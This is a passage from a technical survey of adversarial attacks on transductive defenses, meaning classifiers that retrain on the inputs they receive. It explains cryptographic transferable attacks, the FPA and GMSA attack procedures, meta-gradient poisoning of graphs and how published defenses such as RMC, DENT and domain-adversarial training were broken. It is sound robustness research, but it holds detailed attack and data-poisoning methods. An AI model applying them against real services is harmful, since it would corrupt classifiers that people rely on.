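Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, call this a transferable attack. Its requirements are much stricter than those for the transfer attacks described earlier. The batch must cause many errors whatever the defender computes after receiving it, and every defender within the budget must be unable to tell it from a natural batch. As with Rejectron, the attacker may send any inputs.

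An attacker can easily meet either requirement on its own. It can cause errors by sending bizarre inputs that nobody can classify, but the defender will notice them. If it sends natural inputs to avoid notice, the defender will classify most of them correctly. Cryptography provides inputs that are hard both to classify and to spot, although one would expect harder inputs to be easier to spot.

Suppose each input is an encrypted "yes" or "no," and the task is to say which. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires a secret key, which the defender doesn't have. Among natural inputs, 99% encrypt "no," so a defender who always answers "no" is wrong on 1% of them.

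The attacker now encrypts 5,000 yeses and 5,000 noes and sends them in random order. The encryption adds fresh random numbers to each message, so the defender can't look for repeated inputs. Any efficient defender gets about half of the batch wrong, however it retrains on the 10,000 inputs, because doing noticeably better would mean breaking the encryption. The defender would also have to break the encryption to notice that the batch contains too many yeses.

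A defender in this example learns only which answer is more common. Głuch and colleagues build their attack with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it and get an encrypted result. A defender can then learn a useful rule and apply it to encrypted inputs. The rule will be right about most of them, but the defender can't tell which ones fall in the region where it is unreliable. An attacker who knows something about that region can encrypt inputs from it, and they will look like all the others. The attacker in Głuch and colleagues' construction even needs fewer resources than the defender.

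In a later paper with the same first author, Gluch and colleagues need only ordinary public-key encryption to obtain a transferable attack. They also show how to extend any classification task to a related one that has such an attack.

These tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that image classification is one of them. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic tool, so such a task must be computationally complex. Still, the results rule out a general theorem that an efficient defender can always protect itself by studying the batch before answering.

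### Why a small VC dimension prevents this

The encryption example may seem to contradict Rejectron's guarantee, which also covers arbitrary inputs. A 256-bit secret key allows at most 2^256 labeling rules, so the class has a VC dimension of at most 256. With a million training examples and a million received inputs, Rejectron's bound is about 10%, far below the 50% error the attack causes.

The contradiction disappears once we account for computation time. Rejectron needs a classifier in the class that fits the training data, which here means finding a key that decrypts a million messages correctly. The examples contain enough information to determine the labels, but extracting it would mean breaking the encryption, so no efficient defender can use the guarantee even though it is true.

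Głuch and colleagues show that tasks with bounded VC dimension (one that stays fixed as the inputs get longer) always have a defense, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. A fixed dimension d matters because it limits how many ways the class can label a set of inputs. For d = 2, the class can label 20,000 inputs in at most about 400 million ways, and a computer could check them all if it could list them. For d = 256, the limit has more than 1,100 digits. The designer of the task can keep the encryption secure by making the key longer, but that lets the VC dimension grow.

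### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

In this work, a defender can succeed by answering correctly or by flagging an attack. In one version, by Głuch and colleagues, the defender publishes a fixed model, receives a batch of inputs, and may declare the whole batch hostile, much as a TDS learner can refuse a batch. In another, by Gluch and colleagues, the defender flags individual inputs, and an attack counts as detected if its inputs are flagged at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

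The 2024 paper proves that every classification task has at least one of a defense, a transferable attack or a watermark. To make a watermark, a model's owner trains an accurate model and deliberately prepares inputs on which anyone who starts from that model will make too many errors, even after further training within a smaller budget. Someone who trains from scratch with the owner's budget can classify these inputs correctly, but nobody with the smaller budget can distinguish them from natural inputs. The owner can use them to prove that a model is a copy. A transductive defender who starts from a watermarked model therefore cannot fix it with an update that stays within the smaller budget.

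Gluch and colleagues remove the watermark from the list when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing power. Let S be the larger budget, and suppose that the task is learnable with somewhat less than √S. Then at least one of two things exists:

- an attack with a budget of order S that defeats every defender with a budget well below √S, or
- a fixed model with an alarm, also with a budget of order S, that withstands every attacker with a budget well below √S.

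Their proof again has to deal with the order of moves. If there is no transferable attack, each attack fails against some defender, but that defender may differ from attack to attack. A defense must be a single defender that withstands every attack. The proof obtains one by treating the contest as a zero-sum game, where the minimax theorem replaces the many defenders with one random mixture of them. The mixture must still be small enough to fit the budget.

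When the budgets differ this much, the defender in a classification task has little reason to wait for the attack before choosing a model. If the attack exists, it also defeats defenders with the smaller budget who retrain on the batch, and if the defense exists, the defender can publish a fixed model in advance. The theorem does not cover closer budgets.

The guarantees are also weak in absolute terms. In one example from Gluch and colleagues, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of its inputs and changes the alarm rate by at most one percentage point. The corresponding defense keeps errors to at most 25%, unless the alarm rate differs by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the alarm normally goes off for 1% of inputs, a service would need more than ten million inputs to detect that difference reliably.

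Finding a defense could also take far more computation than the attack. Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the attacker can use T operations, a defender who uses about T² will find a defense whenever their assumptions allow one. Against an attacker who can use a trillion operations, that would be about 10^24.

### Computing after the batch arrives

The exception is Gluch and colleagues' proof that moving last helps the defender on certain generative tasks. Their active defender publishes a model but computes its answers only after the attacker has sent the batch.

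The equivalence for a batch of one does not rule out such an advantage. Gluch and colleagues explain that the active defender can publish its entire procedure as a fixed model only if the procedure fits within the size limit for published models. In their theorem about running time, the active defender uses time S for training and somewhat more than √S for answering, while the published model must run in far less than √S. The advantage comes from letting the active defender compute for longer per answer. The result supports using more computation on each input at test time, but a fixed program allowed the same running time could do the same work.

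Their second theorem concerns data. The active defender may draw new labeled examples after the batch arrives, and a published model can't contain these. Up to constant factors, a defender who trains on a million examples and draws another thousand after the attack withstands attackers who have a million of their own. No fixed model trained on a million examples is safe even against attackers with only a few thousand, up to a factor that grows slowly with the length of the inputs. In the one-round game, all the labeled data are in D, which the attacker has seen. To get a comparable advantage, the photograph service would have to pay people to label new pictures after the uploads came in.

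## How an attacker plans for the retraining

Most of the guarantees so far hold against the best possible attack, but an experiment can only use known attacks. Good attacks are much harder to find when the defender retrains on the attacked inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore designed attacks that take the retraining into account.

### Training as a step in the attack

Most transductive defenses update the model by minimizing some loss L_d, which depends on the training data D and the received inputs U′. If L_a is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, the attacker's task is to

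maximize L_a(F*, V′) over all V′ in N(V),

where F* minimizes L_d(F, D, U′) over all models F.

This is the attacker's objective from the one-round game, with the updating rule written as its own optimization. The two losses can be quite different. In DENT, L_d is low when the model's predictions are confident and spread evenly over the classes, which the defender can check without labels. L_a usually measures how badly the model does on the true labels, but it depends on the attacker's aim. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), for example, the attacker wants the adapted model to fail only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger.

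Chen and colleagues name three difficulties with this problem. Changing the attack changes the model it targets, because the defender trains a new model on each new batch. Private randomness can also make that model different in every run. Finally, training is hard to differentiate through, because each pixel also affects the loss through a training run that may take thousands of steps. They considered replacing the run with a formula from the theory of neural tangent kernels, which describes how very wide networks train, but they knew of no version that covers learning from unlabeled inputs.

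### The Fixed Point Attack

The simplest way around these difficulties is to alternate between attacking and retraining. Chen and colleagues do this in their Fixed Point Attack (FPA), which they adapted from a 2018 method by Lorraine and Duvenaud for tuning the settings of a training procedure.

1. Start with some model, such as the defender's base model, and choose a number T.
2. Keep the current model fixed and use PGD to find the permitted batch with the highest loss on it.
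3. Remove the labels from this batch and run the updating rule Γ on it. The result becomes the current model.
4. Record the new model's loss on the batch that produced it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run T + 1 times, then send the defender the batch with the highest recorded loss.

Step 2 is an ordinary attack on a fixed model, so it doesn't require differentiating through training. Step 4 scores each batch as the referee would, using the model trained on that batch. With T = 0, FPA is just a transfer attack from the starting model.

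The name refers to the outcome the attacker hopes for, in which step 2 returns the same batch twice in a row. That batch would be the most damaging one possible against the model trained on it. The procedure isn't guaranteed to reach this outcome.

Suppose the attacker can choose among three batches, and the defender's retraining can produce two models, F0 and F1. The losses are shares of the batch that the model gets wrong:

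| Batch | Loss on F0 | Loss on F1 | Model after retraining on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | F1 |
| U2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | F0 |
| U3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | F0 or F1 |

FPA starts with F0 and picks U1, on which F0 has a loss of 0.9. Retraining on U1 gives F1, and the loss drops to 0.1. FPA then attacks F1 and picks U2, but retraining on U2 gives F0, and the loss is again 0.1. FPA picks U1 next, and the cycle repeats. The best recorded loss is 0.1, however large T is. FPA never tries U3, because another batch always does more damage to the current model.

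### Batches that survive retraining

To do better, the attacker needs a batch like U3, which works whichever model comes out of the retraining. Chen and colleagues had a reason to expect that such batches exist. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, even between networks with very different architectures. A good attack batch should therefore also defeat models that the defender would have trained on slightly different batches. This suggests a new objective:

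maximize over U′ the minimum, over all batches Ū near U′, of L_a(Γ(Ū), V′).

Chen and colleagues call the models Γ(Ū) a model space. The attacker now wants one batch that does well against all of them.

If Γ is deterministic, the new objective never overstates the damage. U′ counts as one of the batches near itself, so the minimum can't exceed the loss on Γ(U′), the model the defender will train. Maximizing the objective involves many models instead of one, but the batch that the attacker is improving no longer has to be the batch that produced the models. The attacker can train some models, hold them fixed and look for a batch that defeats them all.

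In exchange, the attacker gives up on batches that defeat only the model trained on them. Chen and colleagues accept that such "brittle" batches may exist but argue that they would be hard to find.

### The Greedy Model Space Attack

An attacker can't train a model on every batch near U′, so the Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) uses the models from its earlier iterations. It follows the same steps as FPA, except that in step 2 the attacker looks for a batch that does well against every model so far, including the starting model. The attack is greedy because it adds one model at a time without revisiting earlier choices.

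The attacker can combine the losses in two ways. If the models so far are F0, F1, …, Fi, the averaging form, GMSA-AVG, maximizes

(L_a(F0, V′) + L_a(F1, V′) + … + L_a(Fi, V′)) / (i + 1),

and the minimum form, GMSA-MIN, maximizes

the smallest of L_a(F0, V′), L_a(F1, V′), …, L_a(Fi, V′).

In the example, both forms begin like FPA, because F0 is the only model. They pick U1, retrain to get F1, and record a loss of 0.1. In the next iteration, they attack F0 and F1 together. U1 and U2 each have an average loss of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1, while U3 has an average and a minimum of 0.6, so both forms pick U3. Retraining on U3 gives F0 or F1, and the loss is 0.6 either way.

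The two forms can also pick different batches. Suppose a fourth batch, U4, has a loss of 0.8 on F0 and 0.5 on F1, and retraining on it gives F1. Its average of 0.65 is higher than U3's, so the averaging form picks U4 and gets a loss of 0.5 after retraining. It never picks U3 in later iterations either, because U2 or U4 always has a higher average. The minimum form still picks U3 and gets a loss of 0.6.

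But the minimum form also has a weakness. If the starting model is unusually robust and retraining never produces another like it, an attacker using the minimum form will spend all their effort on a model that the defender won't use, while the averaging form lets the attacker largely ignore that model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on published defenses, neither form was stronger in every case.

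With either form, the losses in step 2 don't guarantee what the loss will be on the next model, which isn't in the collection yet, so the attacker still has to retrain and record the actual loss. Each retraining also uses new random choices, so the collection includes some of the variation caused by the defender's randomness. If that randomness causes most of the variation, the attacker can instead train several models independently and attack them all together. Chen and colleagues did this with ten models for a defense that retrains from fresh random weights.

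### What each iteration costs

In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues set T = 9, so each attack ran for ten iterations and retrained the model ten times. Several experiments used 100 PGD steps per iteration. With that setting, the computation for each image is as follows.

- FPA attacks one model per iteration, so it computes 100 gradients each time, or 1,000 in total.
- GMSA-AVG attacks one model in the first iteration, two in the second and ten in the last. It needs a gradient from every model at every step, or 5,500 in total. The attacker can process the models one after another and add up the gradients, so they don't all have to fit in memory.
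- GMSA-MIN needed more steps to find good batches, so Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of steps by the number of models. The tenth iteration takes 1,000 steps, and every step has to check the loss on all ten models. That adds up to 38,500 loss calculations.

Retraining can take far longer than this. If the photograph service needs a night to retrain, all three attacks need ten nights on the same hardware. Ten machines don't help much, because each training run needs the batch from the previous iteration. An evaluator can wait that long, but an uploader who has to act before the service closes for the day needs much faster hardware or an imitation of Γ that takes less compute. For DENT, which adapts only briefly, Chen and colleagues used three iterations.

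### Differentiating through the retraining

FPA and GMSA run the defender's training without analyzing its steps. An attacker can also analyze those steps to calculate how each change to the inputs would affect the final model.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at zero, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way toward the received input x:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + 0.1 × (x − θ_t).

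Let s_t be the amount by which θ_t changes when x increases by one unit. The same formula then gives

s_(t+1) = 0.9 × s_t + 0.1, starting from s_0 = 0.

After one step the sensitivity is 0.1, after two it is 0.19, and after ten it is about 0.65. Raising x by 0.01 therefore raises the weight after ten steps by about 0.0065. Following training step by step like this is called unrolling. For a network with millions of weights, the attacker works backward from the final loss to the inputs to compute a meta-gradient, which combines an input's direct effect on the loss with its effect through the trained weights.

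Some of the clearest results come from node classification, which means labeling the nodes of a graph. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the model predicts a paper's topic from its words and citation links. The model trains on the known topics of some papers, but the graph it trains on also includes the papers whose topics it must predict, so the standard version of this task is already transductive.

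In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) attack this task by adding and removing edges before the defender trains. Their attacker doesn't know the defender's model, so it uses a simple stand-in with one matrix of weights.

1. Train the stand-in on the known labels and use it to guess the missing ones.
2. Train the stand-in again on the current graph, starting from random weights, for 100 steps.
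3. Calculate the gradient of the final loss on the guessed labels with respect to every possible edge, going back through all 100 steps.
4. Add or remove the one edge that the gradient marks as most damaging, while keeping the graph's general appearance roughly the same.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of changes runs out.

A graph edge is either there or not, so the attacker can't adjust it in small steps as PGD does with pixels. It has to pick edges one at a time, with a new training run for each.

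A graph convolutional network (GCN) classifies each node using its neighbors' features. The following error rates, in percent, are for a GCN after changes to 5% of the edges. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks, and PolBlogs contains links between political blogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
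| Gradient through training | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The attack in the second row also trains the stand-in but treats its weights as fixed when it calculates the gradient, and it did almost no damage. On Citeseer, the full attack made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the links between papers.

Zügner and Günnemann found that their attack did its harm mainly through the trained weights. They altered a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML and compared weights trained on the clean and altered graphs. With the clean-trained weights, the model was almost as accurate on the altered graph as on the clean one. With weights trained on the altered graph, it classified only about half of the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph.

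Unlike the attacker in the one-round game, this one may alter links between labeled nodes and doesn't know the true labels of the test nodes. Giving the attacker those labels made no consistent difference to the GCN's error rate, which fell to 21.0% on Cora-ML, stayed about the same on Citeseer (34.2%) and rose to 25.6% on PolBlogs.

The attacker can also save memory by adding up simple gradients from each training step, without tracing how one step affects the next. The best version of this shortcut raised the error rate on Cora-ML to 21.8%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) still uses the full method to alter the graphs on which parts of graph-aware language models are retrained.

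### Unrolling compared with alternating

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) compared ways of attacking a graph before training. Unrolling was almost always stronger than transferring an attack from a fixed model. They got even stronger attacks by combining meta-gradients with PGD, treating each edge as a number between 0 and 1 during the search. They also report that an earlier method, which alternates between attacking and training much as FPA does, was weaker than even a transfer attack.

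Researchers designed attacks, some that act before training and some that act after it, for seven published graph defenses. Under these attacks, the defenses' robustness scores were on average 40% lower than under attacks transferred from an undefended network. Finding a first working attack took half an hour for one defense and three days for another.

One of the seven defenses, ProGNN, learns a cleaned-up graph together with the network's weights. Attacks transferred to it worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several models with different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen one at each step, which is similar to the averaging form of GMSA. Their meta-gradient attack on ProGNN also stalled until they started it from a graph that already defeated an undefended network.

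An attacker who relies on gradients can also misjudge the effect of combined changes. *EvA* (2025) points out that flipping several edges together can affect the loss differently from flipping each one alone. It replaces gradients with an evolutionary search and reports more damaging attacks than earlier methods.

### Unrolling for image classifiers

The graph attacks unroll 100 training steps of a very small model, but image classifiers are much larger. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that calculating the gradient through training directly would mean storing terabytes of intermediate results, even for a network that reads handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the state of training at a few points and reruns training from there to recover the rest. For 10,000 training steps, it needs about 40 saved states and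 as much computation as five training runs. It gives exact gradients for models with billions of parameters.

Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact gradients of standard training procedures are often infinite and generally useless for optimization, because the final model can change abruptly when the training inputs change slightly. They had to redesign the training procedure so that the model would change more smoothly. Using this method, they poisoned the training data for a CIFAR-10 classifier and cut its accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had only reduced it to 91%.

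That attack changes the training data rather than a test batch, and an attacker who wants to use the same method on a transductive defense faces two obstacles. First, the attacker can't redesign the defender's training, but could build a smoother imitation of it and hope that a batch made with it also works on the real procedure. Second, REPLAY has to repeat a training run exactly, which means fixing every random choice, and the defender will make those choices differently. The attacker would need to average over several runs.

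The usefulness of unrolling also depends on the defense. DENT takes six steps and adjusts few parameters, so an attacker could unroll it with little computation. RMC uses the received picture only to select which stored examples the model trains on. A very small change to the picture usually doesn't alter that selection, so the gradient through the training run is zero, even though a larger change could lead to a different model. Unrolling would then give the attacker no more information than an ordinary attack on the current model.

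### When the defender has already seen the clean inputs

Research on graphs also shows how a transductive evaluation can make a defense look better than it is. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) examined earlier studies in which events happened in a different order from the one-round game. In these studies, the defender trained on the clean graph, including the unlabeled test nodes. The attacker then changed some edges, and the defender had to classify the same nodes again.

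A defender in this position can store the clean graph and classify the stored copy whenever an altered graph arrives. Its accuracy under any attack then equals its accuracy without one. Gosch and colleagues prove that this is an optimal solution to the problem that adversarial training is meant to solve in this setting, provided the original model makes as few errors as possible on the clean graph. But it does not protect nodes that join the graph later.

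The published defenses benefited from the same leak without storing the graph explicitly. Many used self-training, in which a first model guesses the labels of the unlabeled nodes and a second model trains on those guesses. Since the first model had seen the clean graph, its guesses passed information about the clean test nodes to the second. When Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made the network less robust.

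They then combined both ingredients in a more flexible network, and its accuracy stayed almost constant even under very large changes to the edges. It had learned to ignore the edges and recall each node's guessed label from its features, which the attacker couldn't change. Gosch and colleagues recommend testing on nodes that were not in the graph during training.

The defender can't use this shortcut in the one-round game, because it never sees the clean batch. A photograph service could use it if it had received the original pictures in the afternoon and altered versions at night. An experiment on images could allow the shortcut by mistake if the updating rule received the clean test images, or a model's predictions on them, before the attack.

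### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that one search didn't find a damaging batch. In the three-batch example, an evaluator who ran only FPA would report a robust accuracy of 90%, but GMSA shows that it is at most 40%.

Even that figure may be too high. Suppose the attacker could also send a batch U5, with a loss of 0.2 on both F0 and F1, and that retraining on U5 produced a third model, F2, which misclassifies the whole batch. The true robust accuracy would be zero. Neither form of GMSA would find this brittle batch, because its loss is low on every model GMSA has trained.

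Running more attacks and keeping the most damaging result can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can't guarantee any level of robust accuracy. Some recent evaluations still leave out attacks that plan for the retraining. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests its defense on batches that mix clean and attacked images, but describes attacks that differentiate through the adaptation as "a separate, substantially harder study". *ATAC* (2025), a defense that applies a correction at test time to the image and text model CLIP, does include attacks on its complete procedure.

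A guarantee requires a proof that covers every permitted attack. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, provide one for some wide graph networks when the attacker alters the features of a limited share of the nodes before training. Problems with one optimization inside another are NP-hard even when both are linear, so they simplify the problem in three stages:

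1. They use the neural tangent kernel to replace the training of a very wide network with the training of a support vector machine, which has a well-understood solution.
2. They replace the instruction "train on this data" with the equations that any fully trained support vector machine must satisfy. That leaves a single optimization problem.
3. They allow for every kernel value that the attacker could produce, and some that it couldn't, and hand the result to a standard solver.

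If the solver finds that a node's predicted label stays the same in the worst case, no permitted attack can change it. A node may still be safe when the solver finds a possible change, because the third stage gives the attacker more freedom than the permitted attacks allow. The certificate is therefore a lower bound on robustness.

The method supplies only part of the theory that Chen and colleagues were missing. Unlabeled nodes affect the training through their links to labeled ones, but the network, unlike many transductive defenses, doesn't train on guesses about their labels. The computation also grows with the number of labeled examples, which is manageable for a graph with few labels but not for the photograph service's archive.

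## What these attacks did to published defenses

Chen and colleagues tried their attacks on defenses that had looked very strong in earlier tests. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, as the percentage of attacked images labeled correctly. The first column of figures is for the base model alone under AutoAttack. In the next two columns, the attacker computed the images against a fixed model and then passed them to the defense. FPA and GMSA rerun the defender's update, and the last column gives the result for whichever form of GMSA lowered accuracy more.

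| Defense | Base model alone | AutoAttack, transferred | PGD, transferred | FPA | GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary base model | 0.0 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| RMC, adversarially trained base model | 44.3 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| DENT, most robust of seven base models | 58.0 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.0 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 5.5 |

These results date from 2021 and 2022, and the networks are small by current standards. The results are now mainly of interest for how much planning it took to break each defense. A careful transfer attack was enough to break DENT, FPA broke RMC, and only GMSA broke domain-adversarial training.

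### Runtime masking and cleansing

Wu, Yuan and Wu introduced RMC in 2020. Training a robust network can take far more data than training an ordinary one, and they hoped to make up for this with the inputs that arrive while the network is in use. The update is meant to mask the network's gradients and to cleanse the network of "non-robust features", patterns that help with clean images but that a small perturbation can change.

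In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, RMC worked as follows.

1. Before deployment, the defender builds a store of 250,000 images. It contains every training image and four adversarially altered versions of each, all with the correct labels.
2. When a picture arrives, the defender computes its features, which are the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, and finds the 1,024 stored images with the most similar features.
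3. The defender trains the network on those 1,024 images.
4. The updated network classifies the picture, and the defender keeps this network for the next one.

RMC therefore doesn't need a guessed label for the received picture. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the base model classifies it as a dog, the defender hopes that the most similar stored images include altered cats, which are labeled "cat".

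This works very well against transfer attacks. The ordinary base model got every attacked image wrong by itself, but with RMC it correctly labeled 94.2% of the AutoAttack images and 97.6% of the PGD images, compared with 93.1% of clean images. An attack that raises accuracy is clearly not a good test. Accuracy probably rose because the defender had altered the stored images using PGD with the same budget, step size and number of steps as the attacker, so the attacked images resembled stored images whose correct labels the defender knew.

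An attacker using FPA runs the update and then attacks the resulting network. Masking the gradients of the old network therefore doesn't help much if the attacker can compute the gradients of the updated one. FPA cut RMC's accuracy to 8.5%, and GMSA lowered it only slightly further, to 8.0%. The attacker didn't know the defender's random choices or see its stored networks, and had to simulate the sequence of updates.

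With an adversarially trained base model, RMC raised accuracy on clean images from 83.2% to 90.9% but lowered robust accuracy from 44.3% to 39.6%. The updates may have undone part of the adversarial training, because they train on a fixed store and don't compute new perturbations as the network changes. Over five runs with different random seeds, RMC's robust accuracy averaged 38.5% under the stronger attack, compared with 43.6% for the base model. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, robust accuracy fell from 87.7% to 58.8%.

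### RMC+ and the case for attacking many models

An extended version, RMC+, was much harder to break. It uses the current network to renew the altered images in the store, so they stay current as the network changes. In Chen and colleagues' earlier paper, the attacker first sends 100 images computed against the base model, then sees the adapted network and attacks the next image, the only one scored. The PGD-skip attack targets this network directly, without anticipating the next update. The following are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

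| Defense | PGD-skip | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary base model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RMC+, ordinary base model | 75.1 | 60.7 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| RMC, adversarially trained base model | 34.8 | 33.1 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| RMC+, adversarially trained base model | 81.5 | 71.7 | 37.3 | 23.5 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the first table, because here the attacker sees the adapted network and has already influenced it with 100 images.

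The adversarially trained base model alone had a robust accuracy of 46.8% under PGD. An evaluator who stopped at FPA would have concluded that RMC+ improved on this by about 25 points. Evaluation with GMSA-MIN showed that RMC+ had made the model less robust. As in the three-batch example, the attacker needed an image that fooled several updated networks at once.

### DENT and confident mistakes

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, argued that a defender who updates after every step of an attack always has the advantage of the last move. Their defense, DENT, measures the network's uncertainty by the entropy of a prediction,

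H = −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + … + p10 log p10),

where p1 to p10 are the probabilities that the network assigns to the ten classes. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 2.3 if the network spreads its prediction evenly over the classes. It is about 0.08 if the network puts 99% on one class and divides the rest evenly.

The strongest version, DENT+, gives each image its own scale and shift parameters. For a batch of b images, it takes six gradient steps to reduce

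(sum of the entropies of the b predictions) − b × (entropy of the average prediction).

The first term makes each prediction more confident, and the second spreads the predictions over the classes.

Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the network while it was adapting. The attacker's gradient was out of date at each step because it came from a network that had adapted to the previous version of the image. The researchers reported that DENT+ raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained base model from 59.5% to 82.3%, and that DENT's best result beat the top of the public AutoAttack leaderboard, which ranks fixed models, by more than 15 points.

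Wang and colleagues also designed two attacks for DENT. For the first, they mixed attacked and clean images in the same batch, and DENT still generally improved on the base model. For the second, they completed the attack on the fixed base model and then submitted the images to DENT. Against an ordinary network with a budget of 1.5/255, this second attack left accuracy at 82.5%, while running AutoAttack on the adapting network lowered it to 21.2%. They took this as evidence that moving last is an advantage. But an attack designed for a particular defense may simply be weak if it does worse than a general one, and Croce and colleagues advise evaluators to make sure it is the stronger of the two.

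The submitted images were weak because AutoAttack doesn't try to make the network more confident in its answer once that answer is wrong. Reducing entropy reinforces whatever answer the network already favors, so an attacker needs confident mistakes. If the network is only 51% sure that an altered cat is a dog, a small update could still change its answer, but at 99% the update will probably reinforce the mistake.

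Another problem, which Croce and colleagues point out, is that AutoAttack by default returns the original image if it fails to fool the model or if the model was already wrong. The base model in the first table labeled 85.7% of clean images correctly and 58.0% under AutoAttack. With the default setting, AutoAttack would therefore alter only about 28% of the images, and the other 72% would reach the defender unchanged.

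They measured how much this matters on SODEF, a defense that adds a layer based on a differential equation to a robust network. SODEF's robust accuracy was 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images. When they instead raised the loss on every image as far as they could, even where the base model still gave the right answer, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the base model's 53.9%.

Chen and colleagues used a transfer attack of this kind against DENT+, without simulating DENT's update. They ran PGD 14 times on each image, five times toward any wrong class and once toward each of the nine wrong classes, and kept the version with the highest probability on a wrong class. In Wang and colleagues' kind of test, DENT+ appeared to improve on seven base models by 21 to 27 points. Under the strongest attack on each, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. For the base model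 in the first table, DENT's robust accuracy was 78.8% in Wang and colleagues' kind of test and 59.3% under the strongest attack.

FPA and GMSA reran the update but did hardly any better than the transfer attack. DENT takes few steps and changes few parameters, so the updated network probably shares most of the base model's weaknesses. The tests used only 1,000 images, so a difference of one or two points could also be due to chance.

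Reordering the images lowered DENT's robust accuracy more than planning for the update did. When Chen and colleagues sorted the attacked images by label, robust accuracy fell to 50.3%, compared with 58.0% for the base model without DENT. Across the seven base models, using DENT lowered robust accuracy by 2.5 to 7.7 points. The transfer attack was again almost as strong as the others, reducing accuracy to 50.4%. Sorting also lowered DENT's accuracy on the AutoAttack images from 64.4% to 58.0%, even though most of those images were presumably unaltered.

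Honest users could also cause the problem. If most of the uploads to the photograph service one night came from a dog show, DENT's second term would push the model to classify some of the dogs as something else.

### Domain-adversarial training

Researchers developed domain-adversarial training in 2014 to adapt a classifier from one kind of data to another, for example from studio photographs to phone snapshots. Nobody had proposed it as a defense, but Chen and colleagues saw that it fits the transductive setting, with clean training images as one kind of data and the received batch as the other.

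The network has three parts. An encoder turns each image into features, a predictor assigns a label based on the features, and a discriminator tries to tell whether the features came from a training image or a received one. The defender trains the encoder to reduce

(the predictor's loss on the training set) − α × (the discriminator's loss).

So the encoder is trained to lower the predictor's error and raise the discriminator's. The weight α starts at zero and is close to one by the middle of training, which lets the encoder learn useful features first. Chen and colleagues trained a network from scratch for every attacked batch.

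Suppose the attacker has added a faint, fur-like pattern to every upload. The discriminator can use this pattern to recognize uploads, so the encoder learns to ignore it, and the predictor has to rely on other features. The defender doesn't need to know the labels of the uploads or what the pattern looks like.

Under FPA, this defense seemed to be an advance. The network labeled 54.0% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 39.5% for an adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 89.6% compared with 86.1%. But GMSA-AVG reduced its robust accuracy to 5.5%, and GMSA-MIN reduced it to 8.6%.

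One weakness of the method is that it only matches the batch as a whole to the training set. If the encoder gives attacked cats the features of training dogs and vice versa, the discriminator can be unable to distinguish the batch from the training set while the predictor gets every one of these images wrong. Batches that still cause errors after retraining may work by causing such mix-ups, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

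On MNIST, robust accuracy was 96.8% under FPA, 79.4% under GMSA-AVG and 6.2% under GMSA-MIN. In their earlier paper, Chen and colleagues examined why GMSA-AVG did so poorly. In the attacker's simulation, the retrained network had labeled only 11.0% of the chosen batch correctly, but the defender's network labeled 79.4% correctly. At least one of the earlier models the attacker had targeted still labeled 71.3% of the batch correctly, which an average can hide.

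The defender's accuracy changed little when Chen and colleagues retrained with five different random seeds, so its result wasn't just luck. The attacker's simulation was probably the unusual run. The attacker had tested each of ten batches on a single retrained network and chosen the best, which favors results that won't repeat. Retraining several times on each candidate batch would rank the batches more reliably but take more compute.

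The two papers' results differ on CIFAR-10. In the earlier one, FPA was enough to reduce the accuracy of domain-adversarial training to 8.6%, and GMSA-MIN reduced it to 0.1%. Accuracy on clean images also differed, at 92.1% in the earlier paper and 89.6% in the later one, so the networks can't have been the same. Whether an attacker needs GMSA on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on details of the training. The MNIST figures are the same in both papers, and together with the RMC+ results they are the best evidence that attacking many models at once can be necessary.

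### URejectron on traffic signs

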